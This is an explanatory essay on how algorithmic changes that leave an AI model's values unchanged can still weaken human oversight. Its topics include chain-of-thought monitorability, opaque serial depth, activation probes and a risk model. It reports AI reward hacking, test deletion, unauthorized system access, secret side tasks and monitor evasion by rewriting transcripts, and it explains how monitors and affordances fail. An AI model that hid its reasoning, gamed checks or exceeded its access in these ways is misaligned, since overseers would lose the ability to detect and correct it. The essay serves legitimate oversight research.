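# Algorithmic changes that leave an AI system's values intact but alter how well humans can oversee it

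## What an algorithmic change is, and how overseers read a language model

Two language models can have the same goals but differ in how much of their reasoning a person can follow. Suppose a developer builds two models to fix software bugs. One writes several pages of reasoning in English before it changes any code, while the other does equivalent reasoning in its internal numbers and outputs only the changed code. If the two would act alike in every situation, a study of their values would show no difference between them. But a person checking the second model would have only the code to read.

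Oversight means detecting, understanding and correcting what a model does, whether people do this themselves or use tools that act for them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on 25 expert interviews, describes it as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. The role of written reasoning in oversight became news in September 2026. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an anonymous source told *The Information* that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, with a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down.

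If the report is right, that technique is an algorithmic change, meaning a change to a model's architecture, training method, data recipe or way of running, rather than an increase in computing power. The best-known change of architecture is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order while updating an internal state, to the transformer. Rewarding a model for right answers after it has reasoned at length is a change of training method. The data recipe changed around 2022, when developers learned to train smaller models on more text for the same computing budget (researchers call this the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling). A user who tells an existing model to think step by step changes only its way of running, because the network's weights stay the same.

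Some of these changes improve efficiency far more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla rebalancing. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of computing. Future progress may also depend more on new architectures than on refinements of old ones. This matters for oversight because architecture also limits how far a model can reason without writing out its steps.

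A change is value-neutral if it leaves a model with the same goals and dispositions as an equally capable model built without the change. Dispositions here are tendencies to act, such as cheating on a test or admitting a mistake; the number of words a model writes while working through a problem is not one of them. The two models must be equally capable because a stronger model may behave differently simply because it can do more. Developers rarely build the second model, so calling a change value-neutral is usually an assumption.

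### From tokens to reasoning models

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through this whole process is called a forward pass.

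The system then samples a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. For each token, at each layer, attention uses a key vector, which helps determine how much weight the token gets, and a value vector, which carries the content to pass on. A token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so they stay the same as the text grows. The system stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Only the sampled token and the cached vectors carry over from one pass to the next, and of these, people can directly read only the token.

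A chain of thought (CoT) is text that a model writes for itself before it acts or answers. Hashim compares it to working on a scratchpad, where the model writes down an intermediate result that becomes input to the next step.

Developers of reasoning models train them to think aloud at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the well-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, points out that the plain version of this method bases the reward on the final result and does not grade the reasoning. A chain of thought may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, including an intention to misbehave. By contrast, when an older model thinks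 aloud only because a prompt asks it to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes its tests, but instead deletes the test that fails. Its chain of thought contains the sentence "This test is redundant, so I will remove it." The sentence is legible because anyone can understand it. It is faithful only if the agent deleted the test because it judged the test redundant. If the agent deleted the test because the program failed it, and redundancy was an excuse, the sentence is unfaithful. The misconduct is still monitorable, because a monitor that reads the sentence can detect that the agent is about to delete a test and raise an alarm. If the agent had written the same plan in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, a human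 couldn't read it, but a monitoring program might decode it easily.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to check. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) does not measure it, and argues that nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare the text with it. The paper scores legibility and coverage instead. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output.

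Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that success on one property does not carry over to another. In their first study, a model, DeepSeek-14B, looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal direction associated with spotting a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step corresponded to something in the model's computation. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, although it saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. Always choosing the most common grade would have scored 0.53. In the second study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed, but seven analyses of the model's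 internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The samples are small, and in the second study a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor. The results are still enough to show that a model can succeed on one property without succeeding on the other, but not how often this happens.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues argue from the transformer's architecture that, at least for long reasoning, a model cannot do all the work in its cached vectors while writing arbitrary text. If it could, there would be little reason to read its chain of thought.

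A language model computes a vector h(i, l) for each token i at each layer l, using attention and a feed-forward step on the vectors one layer down, h(1, l−1) to h(i, l−1). Each step in a chain of dependent computations therefore moves up one layer. The chain can also move to later tokens, because the cache makes earlier vectors available to them. Unless the system samples a token, however, the chain can't return to a lower layer, so in a model with L layers it ends after L steps. A longer text adds vectors to each layer but doesn't allow a longer chain. When the system samples a token, it draws it from the output of the top layer, h(i, L), and feeds it in as the starting vector of the next position, h(i+1, 0), so the computation can continue from the bottom layer.

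If a 60-layer model carries information forward only through its cached vectors, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 layers. If it also uses the tokens it writes, a chain can run through all 60 layers again for each token, for up to 600,000 layers over 10,000 tokens. To solve a problem that needs thousands of steps, each dependent on the last, the model therefore has to pass intermediate results through the text.

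The ceiling rises slightly with the length of the text when counted in elementary operations, because attention has to add up contributions from more tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable step. They found that it grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that, for a model with vectors of 4,000 numbers, increasing the context from one token to a billion less than doubles the depth.

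Theory and experiment both support the claim that a transformer of fixed depth can solve more problems when it writes out intermediate steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering at once, can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that very shallow circuits can handle. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can, provided its vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Even shallow models could learn modular addition, which parallelises well, without written steps. The other three tasks, composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit, seem to require sequential steps. On these, models without written steps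 needed great depth or failed, while models with written steps succeeded once they had a few layers.

The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as problems grow without limit, and the claim that particular tasks are inherently serial rests partly on unproved conjectures. An overseer can't work out from the theorems how hard a real task must be before a particular commercial model runs out of layers, so finding that out requires testing.

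The argument also depends on the ordinary wiring. In a recurrent network such as an LSTM, each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so the hidden chain lengthens with the text. The move to transformers removed that path, which affected oversight separately from the efficiency gain. Some newer designs may restore it. The forum post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) considers a model that runs the same layers ten times for each token but has cache space for only five of the repetitions. The sixth repetition overwrites the slot of the first. The first repetition for the next token can then read what the sixth stored, so information passes from a late stage to an early one without becoming text. This can happen at every token, so a small number of repetitions per token no longer guarantees a short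 hidden chain.

The wiring sends information through the tokens but does not make them readable, because a model could in principle use English words as a private code. In the second half of their case, Korbak and colleagues argue that because a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, it keeps using words in roughly the human way when it reasons. Sheffield and colleagues argue that sampling helps to preserve this human usage. Training adjusts weights by sending a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through the network, and the signal cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. Training therefore cannot directly reshape an earlier pass's output into whatever numbers best suit a later pass, as it could if the two exchanged vectors.

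The evidence from 2025 was favourable. When Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions, five reasoning models scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. None of those models was trying to hide anything, so the scores apply only to default behaviour. They also can't be extended to later systems. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, for reasons that remain unclear.

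### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect readable reasoning. The first, which they call necessity, is the wiring argument's conclusion that some tasks are too hard for the model unless it writes. For example, a model has to keep notes to compose several thousand permutations in order. The second, propensity, is that models tend to write out their thoughts even when they don't need to. A capable model can probably determine whether 91 is prime within a forward pass, but it may still write out the division by 7. Emmons and colleagues warn that the text for an easy question like this may be a rationalisation after the fact, which is why they tested only hard ones.

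An algorithmic change can weaken either reason without changing the model's goals. Necessity shrinks when a model can do more in each pass, because fewer tasks then require it to write out its reasoning. Propensity is a habit from training, and a penalty on long chains of thought could teach a model to skip steps it used to write. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so, but it is unclear whether they needed to write out these intentions.

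Even when a task requires a model to think aloud, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. The model may write out a lot of harmless reasoning while the incriminating part is short enough to stay in its activations (internal vectors). It is also unclear whether the worst harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage and a model copying its own weights out of a developer's control probably do, since both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They expect this to hold less reliably as people give AI systems more high-stakes work, where one bad action may take little thought. When a task does not require thinking aloud, a monitor may still catch some misconduct, but a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe. A future model that knows someone is reading might omit incriminating reasoning when it can and otherwise disguise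 it.

They also write that some forms of process supervision, in which developers grade the reasoning itself, might make models better aligned but make their chains of thought less reliable for monitoring. In their view, a developer might reasonably accept this if the gain in alignment were dramatic and the loss of monitorability small.

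## How risk can rise while values stay the same

A developer who gives up some monitorability for better alignment accepts a lower chance of noticing misbehavior in exchange for a lower chance that the model misbehaves. Let p be the chance that a model is disposed to some kind of serious misconduct, such as sabotaging safety research, and let d be the chance that overseers catch the misconduct in time to prevent the harm. The chance of serious misconduct that nobody catches in time is then p(1 − d).

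Even if algorithmic progress has been value-neutral so far, it could affect safety in ways other than making models more capable. A value-neutral change guarantees only that p stays the same, and the risk also depends on d. Whether progress has actually been value-neutral depends on evidence about real models.

AI companies already divide the problem in a similar way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, notes that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. Anthropic therefore assesses the model's alignment and the company's monitoring and security separately, then combines the two assessments.

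### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of misconduct is p = 0.05 and the probability that oversight catches it is d = 0.90. The chance of uncaught misconduct is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The developer now adopts an architecture that moves much of the model's reasoning out of the text, and d falls to 0.60. The new model has the same values, so p is still 0.05, but the chance of uncaught misconduct rises to 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 1 in 50, which is four times the original risk. If the developer also halves p, the chance is 0.025 × 0.40 = 0.01, which is still twice the original risk.

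To find how far p must fall to cancel the loss of oversight, write p' and d' for the new values and set the new risk equal to the old: p'(1 − d') = p(1 − d). Dividing both sides by p(1 − d') gives the break-even condition:

p'/p = (1 − d)/(1 − d')

In the example this is 0.10/0.40, or one quarter, so p would have to fall from 0.05 to 0.0125.

The right-hand side depends only on the miss rates, 1 − d and 1 − d'. A fall in d from 0.99 to 0.96 therefore quadruples the risk, just as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 does, because overseers now miss 4 cases in 100 instead of 1. The absolute increase in risk is 0.0015 for the first fall and 0.015 for the second.

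The same condition applies when a change improves values but weakens oversight, as grading a model's reasoning might. If grading lowers d from 0.90 to 0.85, the developer must cut p by a third to keep risk the same. If d starts at 0.99 and falls by the same five points, to 0.94, p has to fall to a sixth of its old value. A small loss of monitorability can therefore require a large gain in alignment to offset it. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores for conduct and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers weigh monitorability, the performance of their monitors and the model's propensity to misbehave together. If monitorability degrades during training, they mention returning to an earlier saved version of the model as one option.

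### What the product leaves out

The product p(1 − d) leaves out severity, so it counts a minor act of sabotage the same as a catastrophic one. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its models includes severity. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's method, which multiplies the probability that a form of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. The same doubt applies to p and d, so the product is useful for working out which quantities to compare but doesn't determine their values.

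Severity matters in practice because changes that weaken oversight often make models more capable as well. According to the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the same material, lists three reasons for the higher risk. A capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, it chooses complex methods that are harder to check casually, and people have a natural incentive to supervise it less. The last two reasons concern oversight. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, and because capability, methods and supervision all changed together, the case can't show how much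 of the increase came from oversight alone.

Deterrence is also missing. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could decide it must avoid being caught, and so do nothing or act only in ways that stay unnoticed for months. A model disposed to misconduct may therefore hold back while d is high and act more often if d falls, even though its goals haven't changed. In the invented example, suppose a disposed model would act half the time when d is 0.90 and every time when d is 0.60. The risk would then rise eightfold, from 0.0025 to 0.02, instead of fourfold. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, had followed such a strategy, because it would have expected some failures along the way.

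The product is also inaccurate if p and d are estimated separately and both estimates fail together. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. According to thezvi, the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A developer might be 90% sure that p = 0.01 and d = 0.95, but allow a 10% chance that p = 0.20 and d = 0.50. Averaging p and d separately gives 0.029 and 0.905, and a risk of about 0.003. Calculating the risk in each case and then averaging gives about 0.010, nearly four times as much, mostly from the unlikely case where the model is both worse and harder to catch.

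A model that has to misbehave many times can give overseers many chances to catch it. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic relies partly on this argument. Several attempts will probably include some on monitored systems, monitoring will probably detect at least one, and staff can then respond. If overseers have an independent 0.90 chance of catching each of three attempts, the chance that they miss all three is 0.001. If the chance of catching each attempt falls to 0.60, they are four times as likely to miss any one attempt and 64 times as likely to miss all three, a chance of 0.064. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a blind spot that hides one attempt will often hide the next.

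### Three routes from weaker oversight to harm

Risk rises most directly when overseers miss misconduct while a model is working. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real third party's system during a cybersecurity test, after a configuration error connected it to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company learned of this only in August. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included this one. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

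The delay occurred because the first search had not covered the right records, not because the model's reasoning was hidden. But the episode shows how much later detection depends on what the records contain. If the model had planned in vectors, a search of the same transcripts could have found its actions but not its reasons for them. Anthropic says that a model able to perform complex tasks without writing about them could hinder detection in this way. The company also tests whether models can complete a secret side task without revealing it. On one such test, SHADE-Arena, the success rate in transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which is still low but represents a change in d.

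Weaker oversight can also let faults in training go unnoticed, which can make the values of later models worse. Suppose a coding exercise rewards any program that passes its tests, and a model learns to write the expected answers into the program. Developers who read the model's reasoning may spot the trick and fix the exercise. Otherwise, training keeps rewarding it, and the habit may reach the finished model or spread into other kinds of misconduct, a spread that Anthropic calls emergent misalignment. Korbak and colleagues list finding such flaws, along with faulty evaluations, among the uses of readable reasoning.

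Anthropic's own tests show that monitoring of training is imperfect even when transcripts are readable. Anthropic tested a central part of its monitoring system on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task. The monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. It did not reliably detect one hack in which a wrong answer was stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. In another test, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of detectable hacks, using up to 50 edits and seeing the monitor's reasoning, and brought about 40% of them below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor.

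Training faults can carry over from one model to later ones. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the code that computes rewards. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The error threatened the honesty of the model's written reasoning more than its values, but a faulty reward could persist across models in the same way. Developers may also train a new model on transcripts from older ones, as Anthropic did, which can pass on the older models' habits. A change that doesn't affect p in the first model to use it may therefore raise p in that model's successors.

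The remaining route concerns what a developer can know. Imagine an audit that would expose a bad disposition with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the developer thought beforehand that the chance of a bad disposition was p, then by Bayes' rule the chance after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.90, a clean audit lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.5%. With d = 0.60 it lowers the chance only to about 2.1%, and with d = 0 the chance stays at 5%. The model may be the same in all three cases, but the developer has less reason to trust it as d falls. Anthropic raises a specific version of this worry, which is that a model that reasons well without writing could silently work out whether it is being tested and behave well only when it is.

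*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies this dependence in the August assessment. Many of the company's claims treat the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that none occurred, which is sound only if the models can't act covertly. An assessed risk can rise for this reason alone. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its newest models as low, up from very low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

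### When the values are known to be good

If p is zero, p(1 − d) is zero whatever the value of d. A developer who knows that a model has good values therefore loses little by reading less of its reasoning, at least as far as misconduct is concerned. Some people think the field is close to this position. In *AI alignment is solved*, an interview with Liron Shapira, the researcher Quintin Pope says he thinks alignment has been "basically solved". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the argument that models absorb an understanding of human values from the human text on which developers first train them, but does not accept that this settles the matter. These claims are about how good a model's values are, but a change could be value-neutral even in a model whose values were bad.

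A developer's knowledge of a model's values depends partly on its ability to detect misalignment. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that this conclusion depends on the argument that Anthropic's assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. A low estimate of the probability of misalignment (p) therefore depends partly on a high estimate of the probability of detecting it (d). If an algorithmic change lowers d, the developer can't keep using the old estimate of p, because that estimate relied partly on the higher d.

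Some evidence that a model has good values would remain even if its written reasoning disappeared. Anthropic reviewed its training exercises for any that would reward a model for seeking power and found none of concern, and that review doesn't require reading the finished model's reasoning. The company also cites its experience with earlier models, which had shown no signs of coherent, dangerous goals. But that experience came from past oversight, and Anthropic gave it less weight than before because the jump in capability to Mythos Preview was unusually large. People could also still observe the model's behaviour in everyday use. The disagreement is over how much confidence the remaining evidence could support.

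If a developer uses strong oversight to establish that a model has good values and then makes a less readable version, the new model has the same values only if the change was value-neutral. Checking that requires overseeing the new model, or at least carefully comparing how the two behave. A contributor to the forum discussion *Sharp left turn discourse* argues that if capabilities grow smoothly, developers gain experience with each generation and can add whatever they find missing from its training. This is plausible, but it also requires developers to be able to see what is missing.

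Outside review doesn't remove the dependence either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's verdict as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

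Even a model with p = 0 would need some oversight. Neither Anthropic's threat model nor p(1 − d) covers honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. A well-meaning model can still delete the wrong database, and readable reasoning may help someone stop it.

### Judging a change by the balance it alters

Differential technology development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a precedent for judging a technology by more than its own properties. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his aim of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom called a development neutral for security if it advances attack and defence equally. A change that is neutral with respect to values may not be neutral in this sense. For example, an architecture that hides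 a model's reasoning could leave the model's goals unchanged but still favour attack over defence, because it makes misconduct harder to detect without improving the means of detection.

Nielsen doubts that people can sort technologies so neatly. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though apparently defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because he thought it could reduce other risks. Training methods that grade a model's reasoning are similarly hard to classify, since they may lower both p and d. The break-even condition is easier to apply than Bostrom's test because it is narrower. It compares two versions of one system and doesn't require a forecast of how a technology will affect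 the world.

Nielsen also argues that markets correct dangers well when they are obvious and fall on the customer. After three Comet airliners crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Markets do this poorly when harm is diffuse, slow or hard to measure. A loss of readable reasoning is hard to measure in this way, because customers can see at once that a model is faster or cleverer, while an overseer's lower chance of catching misconduct shows up only in special tests or after something has gone wrong. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds that the fastest way to more powerful systems is likely to shed little light on how they work. If so, commercial pressure would tend to favour changes that lower d, though this is a prediction and not a finding about any particular change.

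The balance also depends on which tools overseers have by the time developers deploy the change. In the invented example, a new monitor that could interpret the model's vectors and bring d back to 0.90 would return the risk to 0.005. If the monitor arrived two years after the architecture, the risk would be 0.02 until then. A forecast based only on whether new algorithms will alter models' values would miss those two years of higher risk.

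## What overseers depend on: a taxonomy

The probability d that overseers catch misconduct in time depends on several properties of a system, such as readable reasoning, complete logs and weights that stay the same from day to day. An oversight affordance is a property that overseers can use to catch misconduct. An algorithmic change can remove one affordance and leave the others intact, so estimating its effect on d starts with identifying which ones it alters.

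Most accounts of oversight start from the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work into monitoring and intervening. In its account, success depends on how detectable errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and how well the available interventions work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. An algorithmic change mainly affects what overseers can know and do, so the table classifies properties of the AI system instead. Most of the affordances it lists come from published work. The division into six groups is new, and several entries on what strengthens an affordance are inferences.

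| Group | Affordance | What it lets overseers do | What it rests on | What erodes it | What strengthens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reasoning | Legible text | Follow a plan in words | Training on human writing | Heavy reward training that ignores readability | Keeping human writing dominant in training |
| Reading reasoning | Need to write hard reasoning down | Catch plans too long to stay hidden | Limited depth between tokens (architecture) | Recurrence; more skill within one pass | Shallower architectures |
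| Reading reasoning | Weak control over reasoning text | Trust that the text is not staged | A weakness of trained models | Growing ability to shape the text | Longer reasoning, in models tested so far |
| Reading internals | Decodable activations | Detect what the text omits | Stable representations, and access to them | Further training of the model | Refitting probes after each update |
| Reading conduct | Tool calls and logs | See what the model did | Software that records actions (deployment) | Unrecorded ways to act | One logged route for all actions |
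| Reading conduct | Messages in text | See how agents coordinate | Channels that carry only words | Vector messages; shared caches | Blocking other channels |
| Testing | Fixed weights | Apply test results to the released model | Freezing before release | Learning in use | Retesting after each change |
| Testing | Fresh starts | Test without recreating a history | No memory between sessions | Stored memory | Clearing the memory |
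| Testing | Repeatable runs | Reproduce a failure and find its cause | Saved weights and inputs | Changes that nobody saves | Full snapshots of the system |
| Testing | Unrecognised tests | Observe ordinary conduct | Realistic tests and a model that fails to spot them | Better recognition of tests | Tests that resemble real use |
| Keeping up | Manageable speed and volume | Review actions in time | A monitor's capacity relative to agents' output | Faster or more numerous agents | More monitoring; rate limits |
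| Correcting | Stopping | Limit the harm | Control of computers and accounts | Activity beyond that control | Automatic pauses |
| Correcting | Editing, retraining and rolling back | Remove the cause | Faults in a known place; saved versions | Lessons spread through the weights | Separate, readable memory |

### The six groups

Overseers who read a model's reasoning can see its plans as well as its actions, and Korbak and colleagues think a monitor with this access could catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that sees only actions. Overseers benefit when the reasoning is legible and when models need to write hard reasoning down. They also benefit from low chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, meaning that models are bad at following instructions about their reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes tests of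 13 reasoning models, which were told, for example, to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. No frontier model tested complied more than 15.4% of the time. In the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". A model that can't keep a harmless word out of its reasoning may also struggle to keep out an incriminating plan. But these tests measure whether models obey a user's instructions, which is only a proxy for whether they can hide something on their own initiative.

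Overseers who read internals usually rely on probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. It can flag a harmful request or deceptive intent that the model never mentions. Other tools translate activations into words. All these tools work only while the model represents things in the way they were trained to recognise. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes and then updated the models. Duan measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop. Quantization, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory, caused big drops in about 1–3% of cases,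 while fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused them in 43–54%.

Retraining Duan's probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that, for models trained against a probe, refitting the probe at all as the activations changed mattered most. A refitted linear probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, while a frozen probe's direction stayed the same.

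Records of what a model does don't depend on the model describing itself. When an agent edits a file or runs a program, other software carries out the request and can log it. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, the log shows the deletion whatever reason the agent gave for it. Messages between agents provide similar evidence as long as the agents communicate in words. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to disclose whether agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of one another's KV cache. Agents could exchange information in any of these ways without leaving a readable message, even if the log of their actions was complete.

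A test result applies to a released model only if it is the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Freezing the model keeps a test result valid until the next version. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues note in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that a frozen model with no memory gives every user the same probability distribution of outputs for the same input. Testers can therefore run a prompt 100 times to estimate how often a failure occurs, then change one sentence of the prompt to look for the cause. If the model has memory between sessions, users with different histories may get different distributions of outputs for the same input, even if the weights stay fixed.

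A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness as one of the limits on what its alignment results show. Overseers can make tests more realistic, but they also benefit when the model fails to notice the remaining differences from real use.

Whether overseers can keep up depends on when they need to act. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) distinguishes synchronous oversight, in which people watch in real time and can intervene immediately, from asynchronous oversight, in which they review logs periodically. In anticipatory oversight, people set the limits of permissible action before the system runs or between periods of operation. Faster agents can weaken oversight even when every log stays readable. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions an hour and a person needs one minute to check each. Checking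 everything in real time would take about 167 people, or about 1,670 if a new algorithm made the agents ten times faster. Automated monitors make checking at this scale manageable, but they use computing power. OpenAI applies one to all of Astra's tool-using work and says this takes significant computing power.

Detecting a fault helps only if someone can then correct it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes people adapting a system's outputs, intervening when it malfunctions and taking over manual control. When OpenAI uses Astra internally, its monitor pages staff who can stop a workload without knowing why the model misbehaved. Removing the cause is harder. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a developer can delete a harmful document from a model's reference store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. Restoring an earlier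 version of the model removes the pattern only if that version was saved before the pattern appeared.

### Structural and contingent affordances

An affordance is structural if the way people built or deployed the system guarantees it, whatever the model has learned. It is contingent if it depends on the model's habits or present weaknesses. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to do so, and this division extends their distinction to all six groups.

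Frozen weights are structural, because a deployed model cannot change them however capable it is. A text-only channel between agents, a log written by separate software, and the limit on how many dependent steps a model can take between tokens are structural too. Developers can remove any of these, sometimes for reasons unrelated to oversight, but they have to change the design to do so, and other people can examine that change, often before deployment. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a calculator that puts an upper bound on opaque serial depth from the architecture alone, before anyone has trained the model. The bound was 11,268 steps for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of its network for each token. The two designs use a similar number of parameters per token, so some design choices made for efficiency may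 also leave less room for hidden reasoning.

Legible text, weak control over reasoning, stable activations and unrecognised tests are side effects of training, so they can disappear even if nobody decides to remove them. Training that rewards only results does nothing to preserve a habit that doesn't affect them. A weakness, such as poor control over reasoning, is even less likely to last, because developers are trying to make models more capable. A model that gets better at following instructions in general may also get better at following instructions about its own reasoning.

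CoT controllability shows how hard such a change is to predict. OpenAI did not know why it was low or whether it would stay low. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer thinking and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small model, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. The news site Forkast reports that it then rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in its successor, Astra, although the earlier results could have led a forecaster to expect more reinforcement learning to keep it low. Overseers can detect a change like this only by testing each new model.

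Some affordances are partly structural and partly contingent. Architecture limits how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it out, but training determines how well the model uses that capacity. According to the publication Transformer, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. The structural guarantee that a model must write out its reasoning covers only tasks that no setting of the weights could complete within the limit, and many tasks that models now reason through in text may not be among them.

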